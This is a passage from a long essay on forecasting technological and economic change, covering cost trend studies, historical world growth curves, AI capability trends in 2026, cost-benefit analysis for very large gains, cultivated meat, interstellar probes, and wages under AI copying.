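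They then applied the formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, to 82 cents a watt in 2013. The middle forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from about 2 cents to $1.18. This wide range includes a roughly one in twenty chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The forecast is still much more informative for an investor than expert forecasts of American nuclear power costs, which were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

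The study is good evidence that costs follow trends often enough to make extrapolation worthwhile, but it has important limits. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even for the technologies they kept, forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

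They did not model sudden changes of trend either. Several technologies in their data went through such changes, so the error ranges reflect breaks of ordinary size and frequency, but not breaks larger than any in the sample. The method also needs a few years of prices to start from, so it could not have been used in 1940 to forecast nuclear weapons. Popper's point about future knowledge applies fully here, since nobody can extrapolate the price of something not yet invented.

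The two studies are more compatible than their conclusions might suggest. AI Impacts looked for jumps and found most of them in individual features. Farmer and Lafond gathered whatever cost data they could find, kept the technologies that improved, and found fairly steady progress. Together, the studies suggest that someone with a few years of prices for cultivated meat could make a useful forecast with realistic error bars, if the rest of the economy continued roughly as before.

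### Two million years of world output

It is less clear that the rest of the economy will continue as before. The record of steady growth in American incomes starts after the Industrial Revolution, so it cannot show how often changes of that size happen.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) found that three growth modes describe estimates of total world output since two million BC well. Output doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 909 years under farming. In the industrial mode it would eventually double every 6.3 years, but the changeover is so gradual that Hanson expected the industrial part of the economy to overtake the older part only around 2020.

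Extrapolating from one growth mode can produce badly wrong forecasts once the next begins. World output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, from about $741 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars, whereas at the farming-era rate it would have grown by 16 percent.

To join the modes together, Hanson combined them with a formula in which one number, $a$, controls how sharp the changeover is:

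$$C(x,y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

If $x$ is output from farming and $y$ is output from industry, setting $a=1$ adds them. A larger $a$ makes the change from one to the other more sudden, and an $a$ close to zero makes it very slow. For the change from hunting to farming, the best-fitting $a$ was 2.4, which makes sense if the two competed for the same land. For the change from farming to industry, it was 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better ploughs.

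He also tried a sum of four exponentials. It fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but it needs an extra mode between farming and industry that is hard to interpret, and its industrial mode doubles every 15 years.

Both fits give a crude forecast of the next mode if the next speed-up is about as large as an earlier one. In the three-mode fit, each new mode has been roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-exponential fit gives a doubling time anywhere from two or three weeks to four years. So two curves that fit the past almost equally well can give forecasts that differ a hundredfold. Each forecast also rests on only three or four earlier speed-ups, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human population.

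David Roodman drew a single accelerating curve instead of separate modes. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), he fitted world output since 10,000 BC with a model in which a larger economy tends to grow faster. Without its random ups and downs, the curve has the form

$$Y = \frac{C}{(T-t)^k}$$

where $Y$ is output, $t$ is the year, and $C$, $k$ and $T$ are constants that come from the data. As $t$ approaches $T$, output heads for infinity. Roodman estimated $T$ at 2047, give or take 16 years. On that curve, output is $500 trillion ten years before the end and about sixty times as much one year before it.

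Nobody, including Roodman, believes that output will become infinite, but the acceleration follows from fairly ordinary growth theory once an economy can invest in research. Growth speeds up because everyone can use a technology at once. In his illustration, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles all four. Twice the workers with twice the machines and skills would double output, and technology that makes everything twice as productive doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much as before, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

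Standard models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that investment does not affect. The resulting steady growth matches the past century in rich countries, but it follows directly from that assumption.

The fits make very different predictions, and some have already failed.

| Fit | Prediction | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, three modes | Next mode doubles output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks; one set of estimates starts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072 | Fitted to data up to 1900, it gives a 22-fold rise by 2000; the actual rise was 37-fold |
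| Hanson, four exponentials | Next mode doubles output in anything from weeks to four years; possible starts run from 1963 to 2162 | The same test gives a 35-fold rise, very close |
| Hanson, simple hyperbola | Infinite output in 2004 | Wrong |
| Roodman, accelerating curve | Infinite output around 2047 | Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model expects |

Hanson's preferred fit did worse on the twentieth century than the other, mainly because it put the changeover to industry forty years too late. He concludes that his method is better at estimating growth rates than dates. But the growth rates now look doubtful too. His three-mode fit implies that output should have been doubling about every 13 years around 2010, but by Roodman's figures the latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

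Critics of these curves have two main complaints. The first is that nobody measured output in 5000 BC. Hanson took most of his early figures from the economist Brad De Long, who derived them from population estimates. Hanson replaced the very earliest with figures based on genetic evidence. Roodman's first data point is four million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence, and his next is 5,000 years later. Estimating output from population is reasonable as a rough method, since most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence. But a curve that fits the ancient data closely is mostly fitting a guess about population.

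The second complaint is that the acceleration seems to have stopped around 1960. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, whereas the 1960 model that predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026 required it to keep rising. Output growth has slowed less, partly because China and other poor countries have been catching up, which they can't do forever.

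The more serious objection concerns the mechanism behind growth as well as the data. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes a loop in which more ideas led to more output, then more people, then more ideas. The loop broke when richer people started having fewer children. A curve fitted to data that includes the thousands of years when the loop worked will therefore overestimate growth in the decades since.

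Roodman tested the curve by fitting the model to the data available at each date and simulating what might come next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above at least 90 percent of the simulated paths, and all four figures since 1990 were unusually low. A single smooth curve seems to miss both the suddenness of the Industrial Revolution and the steadiness of recent growth, which is some evidence for separate modes.

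That supports the gradual view less than it may seem to, because if history consists of distinct modes of growth, we would see a long period of steady growth before a change as well as in the absence of one. Cold Takes argues that an economic explosion this century is plausible on either reading, but admits that the case is somewhat weaker with separate modes, since there is no strong reason to expect the next one to resemble the earlier ones.

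It also points out that most growth models predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods, regardless of what happened in 5000 BC. Machines that can do research would restore the feedback loop, because an economy could turn output into more researchers without population growth. The historical curves add little to this argument, and we can't use them to predict when it will start to apply.

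### Ability and output in 2026

AI's abilities have clearly left some of their earlier trends. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predicted unseen text from the company's own code after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The usual measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

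Nine months at the new rate bring a little over five years of progress at the old one, so by November the models were between four and five years ahead of trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, but the models would pass that mark by late 2027 if the new rate continued.

gw (2026) offers another, fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research more or less at once. If so, the old trend was too flat, and much of the recent fall is catching up. gw treats this as the default explanation until someone finds a better one, without claiming that it is definitely true, which seems fair for data from a single company.

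Other measures of ability show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, which it attributed to reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). One index of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index, began rising about twice as fast in 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page of running comments, points out that this change came mostly from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's pace similarly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace.

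The index and the loss figures also differ for 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR observed in a December note that loss had broken its trend while two indexes of ability had not, and suggested that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. In AI Impacts' terms, loss is a feature rather than a measure of what the product is for. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also argues against treating loss as a measure of ability, because loss ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

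Mathematics is a stronger example of a break from trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that the news in mid-2025 was that AI systems had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the last few months of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems. On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's internal models solved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. djbinder thinks this has no precedent in the history of science, and that the closest comparison may be the experience of professional Go players after AlphaGo, although Go players can still compete with one another, while a theorem stays proved once AI has proved it.

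The cost of a result has fallen too. In October OpenAI released papers on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. About 63 percent of the papers contain full solutions, and another 27 percent solve special cases. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, enough to pay a mathematician for only a short time. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in power without a clear gain in value for money, whereas AI appears to have brought both to mathematics.

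American economic growth, by contrast, was still stable at roughly 2 percent a year in the summer of 2026, according to Jones. Most of the mathematical results came later, but there is little reason to think they have raised output much.

For one thing, few people were paying for proofs, which, like the *Great Eastern*, arrived well before there were customers for them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use constantly, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to adopt it soon. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Many people mocked the statement, but it is a fair observation about demand.

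Aaronson expects that people who understood the new ideas would eventually find practical uses for some of them. That would take time, as would the reorganisation of firms that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Until then, weak links would limit output even if mathematics became free. So the gradual view can easily explain the events of 2026.

Steady growth at this stage is also consistent with the view that growth is about to explode, because most of the gain in Jones's model comes late. Steady growth therefore doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks AI will learn, or how soon.

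A better test might be to look for something small that is growing very fast. Hanson suggests that a new growth mode would exist inside the old economy well before it affected the total. In his example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. The whole economy later grew at close to the journals' rate. Someone who noticed this at the time would have had an early clue to that faster growth, though probably not a convincing one, because most things that outgrow the economy slow down once they become a large part of it.

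Total economic output might give very little warning of a break in trend. Hanson worked through a hypothetical transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks. In 2040 the growth rate rises by less than 0.4 percent of its usual value, so 4 percent growth would become at most 4.016 percent. In 2041 it is 6 percent above its usual value, or about 4.24 percent, which most economists would attribute to a good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

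## Whether costs still decide when capability is very great

An official judging a large public project just before Hanson's hypothetical transition would probably use cost-benefit analysis, which compares the money value of what a project provides with the money value of what it uses up. This method works well for a bridge or a clinic but badly for anything that would make everybody ten times richer, because analysts usually treat a change as marginal and value every unit of a gain at what people would pay for the first.

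### Valuing a very large gain

Take somebody who consumes $c$ a year and gains $\Delta$. Economists often assume that wellbeing depends on the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount however rich the person already is. On that assumption, the marginal method and the correct one give

$$\text{marginal value} = \frac{\Delta}{c} \qquad\qquad \text{correct value} = \ln\frac{c+\Delta}{c}$$

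| Change in consumption | Marginal value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Doubles | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| Rises tenfold | 9 | 2.3 |
| Falls by half | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| Falls by 90 percent | −0.9 | −2.3 |

The marginal method overstates the value of the tenfold gain by a factor of almost four, and it understates large losses. For example, a coin toss might multiply your consumption by ten if it lands heads and cut it by 90 percent if it lands tails. The toss is worth 4.05 on average by the marginal method, more than a guaranteed quadrupling, but exactly zero by the correct method. The right-hand column is therefore the one to use when weighing a technology that might make us either very rich or very poor.

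Dietz and Hepburn, in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examine how serious such errors are in practice. For a one-off gain of 10 percent, the marginal method overstates the benefit by about 5 percent, enough to make some bad projects look worthwhile.

Marginal analysis can also undervalue a policy. Suppose a policy raises consumption by 1 percent in each of the next hundred years, and we count wellbeing equally in every year. Marginal analysis adds up the hundred gains and equates the policy to a single payment today of one year's consumption. The payment that would do as much good is about 1.7 years' consumption, because the last dollars of such a large payment would do less good than the first.

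Both of the real cases in the paper contain large errors in this direction. One is a plan to stabilise carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, which Dietz and Hepburn ran through a standard model of the climate and the economy for 2005 to 2205. On one plausible set of assumptions, the marginal method undervalued the plan by $25 trillion, roughly 30 percent of its true value. With logarithmic utility the error was smaller in dollars, but two of the three marginal estimates showed a net loss where the true result was a small net gain. The other case is a hydroelectric dam in Laos, whose construction alone cost about a tenth of national consumption. Of 103 published estimates of the value of cutting carbon emissions, 62 ignored the problem by taking future growth as given, whatever the policy did to it.

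The correction fixes only the assumption that a dollar does as much good for a rich person as for a poor one. Dietz and Hepburn note that it does not account for changes in relative prices. If everyone became ten times richer, bread might cost the same as before while a house by the sea cost fifty times as much, and a single figure for total consumption would not show this.

The correction also depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, $\eta$ (eta), which is 0 if an extra dollar is always worth the same and 1 in the logarithmic case. Very few economists would put it much below 0.5, and some who work on climate prefer 2 to 4. For a 10 percent rise in consumption, the choice hardly matters, since the gain is worth 0.098 if $\eta$ is 0.5 and 0.091 if it is 2. For a tenfold rise, the gain is worth 4.3 if $\eta$ is 0.5 but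 0.9 if it is 2. With $\eta$ at 2, even infinite wealth would be worth only 1, the same value the marginal method gives for a doubling. The evidence on $\eta$ comes from people with present-day incomes, so using it to value the wealth of a spacefaring society is a long extrapolation.

### Missing options and trivial prices

An analyst who got all of this right could still reach the wrong answer by overlooking the best option. Suppose a company owns an asteroid and sees only two options, leaving it alone or building a farming habitat worth $100 million. The habitat seems to cost nothing except its materials. But if the company could also turn the asteroid into a computer worth $10 billion, building the habitat means giving up that $10 billion. An analyst who doesn't know about computers will miss this cost, however they adjust the value of money.

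The opposite problem arises when the list is complete and the prices are right, but the differences between them are too small to affect people's choices. A household with an income of $50,000 might be willing to pay 1 percent of it, or $500 a year, to eat meat from an animal instead of a vat. If cultivated meat saves the household $800 a year, it will switch. But if its income rises tenfold and all meat becomes ten times cheaper, it would pay up to $5,000 a year for animal meat, and switching would save it only $80. It will then keep eating animal meat, even though its tastes and the ratio of the two prices haven't changed.

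This reversal invalidates forecasts that rely on the cheaper product winning, but it doesn't refute economic theory. Costs predict behaviour well when the price difference is large compared with what buyers would pay to satisfy a preference. Very great wealth shrinks the price difference and increases what buyers would pay.

### Will anyone farm animals in space?

All three errors turn up in the argument about meat. The case that farming will vanish starts from efficiency. An animal uses most of its feed to keep warm, move about, and grow parts people don't want to eat, such as bones and a brain. Growing meat in a vat could in principle avoid all of that. Reardon extends this reasoning to whole planets in arguing against pastures in space. One commenter on *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* put the chance of farms spreading through space at about 1 percent, and called the opportunity cost of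 reshaping planets for "meat creatures" stupidly high. The post's own estimate was about 50 percent.

People who doubt the efficiency argument have some good replies. The gap in efficiency is smaller than the example of beef suggests, since chickens and shrimp can gain a kilogram on less than two kilograms of feed, and cells grown in a vat also need nutrients. Nobody yet knows how to grow the full range of cuts and products that people buy. People also still produce silk, even though it is a very expensive way to make fibre. Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who did most to popularise space colonies, expected in 1974 that the colonists would get much of their protein from poultry and pork.

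Taste may also affect which meat people choose. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers* cites a finding that most people in Britain and the United States would try cultivated meat, but only about 13 percent would prefer it to ordinary meat. Such surveys are weak evidence, according to the post, since most people saw little use for computers before they had one. People might even come to prefer the taste of cultivated meat. Another commenter pointed out that muscle evolved to keep the animal alive, not to taste good, and imagined chefs choosing the fat, marbling and fibre direction.

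When industrial chicken farming took off in the second half of the twentieth century, people ate the cheaper chicken in addition to other meat, according to *Cultivating doubt*. A commenter disagreed and read the paper's chart as showing that chicken displaced about 40 percent of beef. Even if the commenter is right, about 60 percent of beef consumption remained after decades of competition from a cheaper meat that nobody found unnatural.

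Price is irrelevant to some buyers, however wealthy they are. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI) notes that if cultivated meat isn't halal, it won't be an option for as many as two billion people. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, approved eating it under certain conditions. That decision may have increased future demand more than a large price cut would have, and nobody could have predicted it from a cost curve.

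Governments can also ban the cheaper option. In March 2026 a federal appeals court let Florida's ban on cultivated meat stand, and the judge likened it to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026). The governor had presented the ban as protection for Florida's farmers. DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026) adds that other parts of the case are still undecided, and that the trial judge thought the ban might not benefit the state's meat industry.

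Some people expect bans on cultivated meat to collapse because a government can't protect an expensive industry from a cheap, clean competitor forever. This is plausible as long as the saving is large enough for people to care about. Voters have a reason to complain about a ban that costs each household $800 a year, but hardly anyone would lobby against one that costs 25 cents. The economic pressure on bans may therefore be strongest soon after cultivated meat becomes competitive, and fade as people get richer.

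AI seems unlikely to remove these obstacles as easily as the technical ones. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, assesses where AI could help the industry if nobody builds AGI in the next five years. Its most optimistic entry for overcoming political bans is "lean no", and for consumer acceptance it is "unclear". If AI tools fulfil their promise in the laboratory, Rethink Priorities expects institutions or consumers to become the binding constraint, or the weak link in Jones's terms.

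The strongest reply from the other side is that this reasoning assumes the future will be too much like the present. When one commenter argued that companies have a century of experience with farming animals and almost none with growing meat in vats, another compared this to a forager concluding that people of the future will live on wild plants because foragers have had centuries of practice. This seems right as an answer to the argument from experience. Know-how gives farming a cost advantage only while it is expensive to acquire, and a civilisation with superintelligence could presumably work out either technology from scratch.

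Foraging now supplies only a small part of our food, but it hasn't disappeared. People still pick mushrooms and hunt deer, mostly because they enjoy it, and fishing fleets still catch around 90 million tonnes of wild fish a year. If animal farming shrank to a similarly small role in a very large civilisation, the remaining farms could still hold far more animals than live on farms today.

The rejoinder is stronger as a claim about missing options. Both sides of the argument about price compare raising cows with growing meat in vats, and both assume that people will still eat meat. Digital people would not need to eat. Engineers might also breed animals with no capacity for experience, and one commenter thought it would be strange if they could adapt farming to another planet but couldn't do that. On the other hand, new options can create reasons to keep animals, such as growing organs for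 transplant. Nobody can assign a probability to options that nobody has thought of, but the many ways farmed cows could become irrelevant are a reason to doubt any confident forecast that people will still keep them.

If people keep eating animals, greater wealth would at least make it easier to afford treating them well. Suppose decent conditions doubled the cost of a year's meat from $10 to $20. A millionaire would barely notice, and a mild majority preference for happier animals could become law with little resistance, as it did for foie gras in some places. This is far from guaranteed, because farms already neglect some improvements that would cost very little.

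### The price of reaching other galaxies

Present costs are also a poor guide to how far anybody will travel. Putting a kilogram into low orbit has recently cost roughly $3,000 at commercial list prices. At that rate a 300-gram steak costs $900 in freight, so the first settlers beyond Earth would have excellent reasons to eat plants. (Some people are working on fish farms for the Moon all the same, according to a comment on *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*.)

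Very little of the $3,000 pays for the energy the cargo needs. A kilogram has about 33 megajoules more energy in low orbit than on the ground, or about 9 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about a dollar from the grid. The rest pays for the rocket, the fuel it burns to lift its own fuel, and the people who build and launch it. The price could fall a thousandfold without coming near a physical limit, so although it is a guide to the next few launches, we can't use it to predict costs centuries from now.

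In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) start from physical limits. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that machines will be able to do any task that can be done. They describe a 30-gram machine that lands on an asteroid, copies itself, and then builds whatever else its makers want. For comparison, they point out that an acorn that builds an oak can weigh one gram.

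To launch these machines, they would take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. These power the mining of material for more collectors, which power more mining. Each batch of rock takes five years to turn into working collectors, but growth is exponential, so Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

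The collectors then power launchers that fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. A probe needs a rocket only to slow down when it arrives, and the type of rocket determines how fast the probe can sensibly travel.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed, as share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50 percent | 116 million | 30 minutes |
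| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 percent | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99 percent | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The figures in the last column are for collectors that turn a third of the Sun's light into useful power and launchers that lose half of that power. They also include spares, with two probes per galaxy for the slower designs and 40 for the antimatter one.

The world uses about 600 exajoules of energy a year. Launching a single fusion probe would take three years of that supply, and launching all 1.5 billion would take more than four billion years of it. A civilisation that already had the collectors would gather enough energy for the whole fleet in six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that it could launch the fleet as a side project.

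The estimate in "Eternity in Six Hours" depends heavily on the assumption that a replicator weighs 30 grams. The paper's cautious alternative is a 500-tonne replicator, based on a detailed design from 1980. The fusion fleet would then need all the collected power for 11,400 years, about as long as people have farmed. That is still short compared with the age of a galaxy, but it would be a major commitment of energy.

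They think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most open to doubt. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade, which they assume is the most a probe can survive.

 The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous specks. For the most distant galaxies this gives about 31. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to some 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic, although by their own formula a galaxy one tenth as far away would need no more probes than before.

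If Armstrong and Sandberg are roughly right about the cost, the wishes of the average person matter much less. A project that takes six hours of everyone's income needs broad support when income is small, but in a rich enough civilisation one enthusiastic sect or club could pay for it. They list several groups who might, including religious movements and dissidents who want to get away. Similarly, surveys of typical consumers would be little help in predicting whether anyone takes cattle to another star to start a ranch, unless the majority decides to stop them.

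### Energy, time and rival uses of matter

Some resource requirements don't shrink as people get richer. A fusion rocket needs a starting mass of about 20 kilograms to slow 30 grams down from half the speed of light. It needs nearly 14 tonnes to do so from 80 percent of light speed, and more than a billion tonnes from 99 percent. Better engineering can replace fusion with antimatter, but faster probes will still take more energy.

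Slow travel also means losing galaxies that no amount of wealth can bring back, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them out of reach. A fleet travelling at half the speed of light can reach fewer than 3 percent as many galaxies as one travelling at 99 percent of light speed.

Matter and energy have rival uses at any level of technology. Mercury, for example, can't both remain a planet and be made into a swarm of mirrors. Whether anyone feels this as a cost depends on how much demand there is. In round numbers, a person needs 100 watts of food energy, crops store 1 percent of the sunlight that falls on them, and animals turn a tenth of the energy they eat into meat. An all-meat diet therefore takes 100 kilowatts of sunlight per person, so ten billion people could eat nothing but meat on less than three trillionths of the Sun's output.

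However, energy use that grew by 2 percent a year from today's level would reach the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years. If the population grew as fast as the economy, people would be no richer than we are, and the price of meat would matter to them as much as it does to us. Hanson's ems, who earn barely more than their running costs, would be very sensitive to prices. The claim that taste will decide therefore depends on wealth per person continuing to rise, which copying minds could prevent.

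What the owners of resources want also matters. Suppose a rancher could become a thousand times richer by selling a planet to people who would fill it with computers. Under the marginal method that gain is worth 999, so keeping the ranch looks irrational. With logarithmic utility the gain is worth 6.9, and with $\eta$ at 2 it is worth just under 1, so a rancher who loves the place might well refuse. The efficiency argument is therefore weaker than the huge ratio of returns suggests, at least for owners who want the money for themselves.

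The marginal method is exactly right for some owners, such as the total utilitarians Armstrong and Sandberg mention, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. To them the billionth inhabited star is worth as much as the first, so $\eta$ is 0 and every wasted kilowatt counts in full. They would always want more, and would outbid most people for any planet for sale. Whether the rancher could safely refuse their offer would depend on power as well as price.

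## Whether a much stronger party would trade or seize

The rancher can keep his planet only if the people who want it have to buy it from him rather than seize it. Economists usually assume that they have to buy it. Under that assumption, comparative advantage gives even a very weak seller something to offer, and people who expect a superintelligence to trade with us often rely on this result.

### Adam, Betty and Betty's copies

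Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains comparative advantage with two growers. In a season, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at growing both, but she gives up only 2 carrots for each banana she grows, while Adam gives up 4. If Adam gives Betty 3 carrots for a banana, he gives up one carrot fewer than if he had grown the banana himself, and she gets one carrot more than she gave up to grow it. Any rate between 2 and 4 carrots per banana leaves both better off.

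Adam's overall productivity doesn't affect who should grow what. Hendrickson imagines a technology that makes Adam ten times as productive, so he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He still has to give up 4 carrots to grow a banana, so he should still grow carrots and trade them for Betty's bananas. The same would be true if Betty became a thousand times as productive.

However, there is only one Betty in this example, and while she is growing carrots she can't grow bananas. Suppose somebody can copy her, as owners copy ems, and a copy costs $100 a season to run. Hendrickson gives a rule for choosing between a worker and a machine. For a task $j$, it is cheaper to use the worker when

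$$\frac{w}{L(j)} < \frac{c}{A(j)}$$

where $w$ is the wage, $c$ is the price of computing, and $L(j)$ and $A(j)$ are what the worker and the machine produce. For carrots this means $w/8 < 100/10$, so Adam gets the work at any wage below $80. For bananas the limit is $40. Adam still has a comparative advantage in carrots, but his work is worth at most 0.8 of what a copy costs to run. If that cost falls to $10, nobody will pay him more than $8.

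This is less alarming if there is spare land, because carrots get cheaper too. Ten carrots now cost $10 to grow, so $8 still buys the 8 carrots Adam could have grown himself. He also gains from trade, because competition between the copies brings the price of a banana down to 2 carrots. He can swap his 8 carrots for 4 bananas, when he could have grown only 2.

Once land runs short, Adam can live by his own work only if he keeps his land. Suppose every plot is in use, and running a copy costs the equivalent of 1 carrot a season. A copy grows 10 carrots on a plot, so the copy's owner can afford a rent of up to 9, and competition pushes the rent to about that level. Adam grows only 8, so he can't pay the rent even if he eats nothing. If he owns his plot, he can live on his 8 carrots, or rent the plot to a copy's owner for about 9 and stop working.

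Hendrickson makes two arguments against the view that copying will end human work. New copies need computing power, which raises its price relative to wages, and cheaper labour encourages people to invent new tasks for workers. These are good reasons to think Adam will find a job, but they don't show that it will pay enough to live on. Hendrickson concedes that comparative advantage would be little comfort to workers if wages fell that low.

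The reason computing is expensive also matters. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage will protect human jobs if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a cap on the land and energy data centres may use. A law that allowed only one Betty would keep her time valuable and rents low, so Adam could keep selling her carrots. But if copies and people compete for the same land, demand for more copies raises Adam's rent. Smith therefore thinks the loss of land and energy to AI is a greater economic danger than the loss of all jobs.

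### What a replaceable worker earns

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for a whole economy. He assumes that AGI arrives and that the supply of computing power then grows without limit. Replicating one unit of a given kind of work takes $\alpha$ units of computing, so the total amount of that work is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the work people do and $Q$ is the computing power devoted to it. A person who does one unit of the work frees $\alpha$ units of computing for something else. If each unit of computing adds $A$ to output, the wage in the long run tends to

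$$W = A\alpha$$

Suppose it takes 10 units of computing to replicate an hour of a nurse's work, and each unit adds $3 to output, so the nurse earns $30 an hour. If the supply of computing then grows a millionfold, output grows by roughly as much, but the nurse still earns $30. Wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, even though nobody's wage has to fall.

Better algorithms don't necessarily lower the wage either. If they halve the computing needed for every kind of work, the nurse frees 5 units of computing instead of 10, but each unit now adds $6. The wage does fall if machines improve faster at nursing than at other work.

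Restrepo compares estimates of computing power for computers and human brains. A 2023 estimate puts the world's computers at about $10^{21}$ operations a second, and estimates for one human brain run from $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$, so all those computers together matched roughly 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The long-run limit for computers might be $10^{54}$ operations a second, compared with at most $10^{28}$ for the brains of ten billion people.

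Restrepo explains why having a comparative advantage in something wouldn't let people keep any essential work to themselves. If only people did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while everything else grew. The task would then limit total output, and it would become profitable to have computers do it too. Similarly, a large country that trades with a small one can end up making both goods, as Betty's copies do, and its costs then set the prices. People may keep some work that the economy can grow without, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, but the pay there has to stay below $A\alpha$, or it would be worth automating that work too.

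Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up poorer. Suppose 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked there as people did before AGI. If they produced more in the zone than outside, the move would raise total output. That is impossible if a competitive economy already uses everything as productively as it can, so total wages outside must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

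The argument fails if the people in the zone need land or anything else scarce, because they would have to bid for it against the AGI economy. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents combined would still rise. This is true of Adam, whose 8 carrots become 9, but it does not help a worker who has no plot.

### The argument about horses

The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on farms. Horses could still pull ploughs just as well, and they presumably had a comparative advantage in something. But their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and pasture, and they could not own land to graze on.

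Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, replies that horses had basically one job, whereas people have many. People also do the spending. When AI makes something cheaper, they spend the savings on something else, and demand for human labour disappears completely only if nobody buys anything that a person helped to make. He supposes that AI takes over 85 percent of the economy and that the other 15 percent of spending goes to things like elder care, surgery and live performance, with human labour making up at least 30 percent of their value. Labour's share of income is then at least

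$$0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$$

or 4.5 percent. If labour gets about 60 percent of income today and the economy grows a hundredfold, workers would together earn more than seven times what they earn now.

Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, so labour's share of income falls to zero in his analysis. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team of therapists were available at any hour. Albrecht thinks many people would pay extra for the human. He cites an experiment in which exclusive ownership raised the value of an artwork by 44 percent if a person had made it, but by only 21 percent if an AI had.

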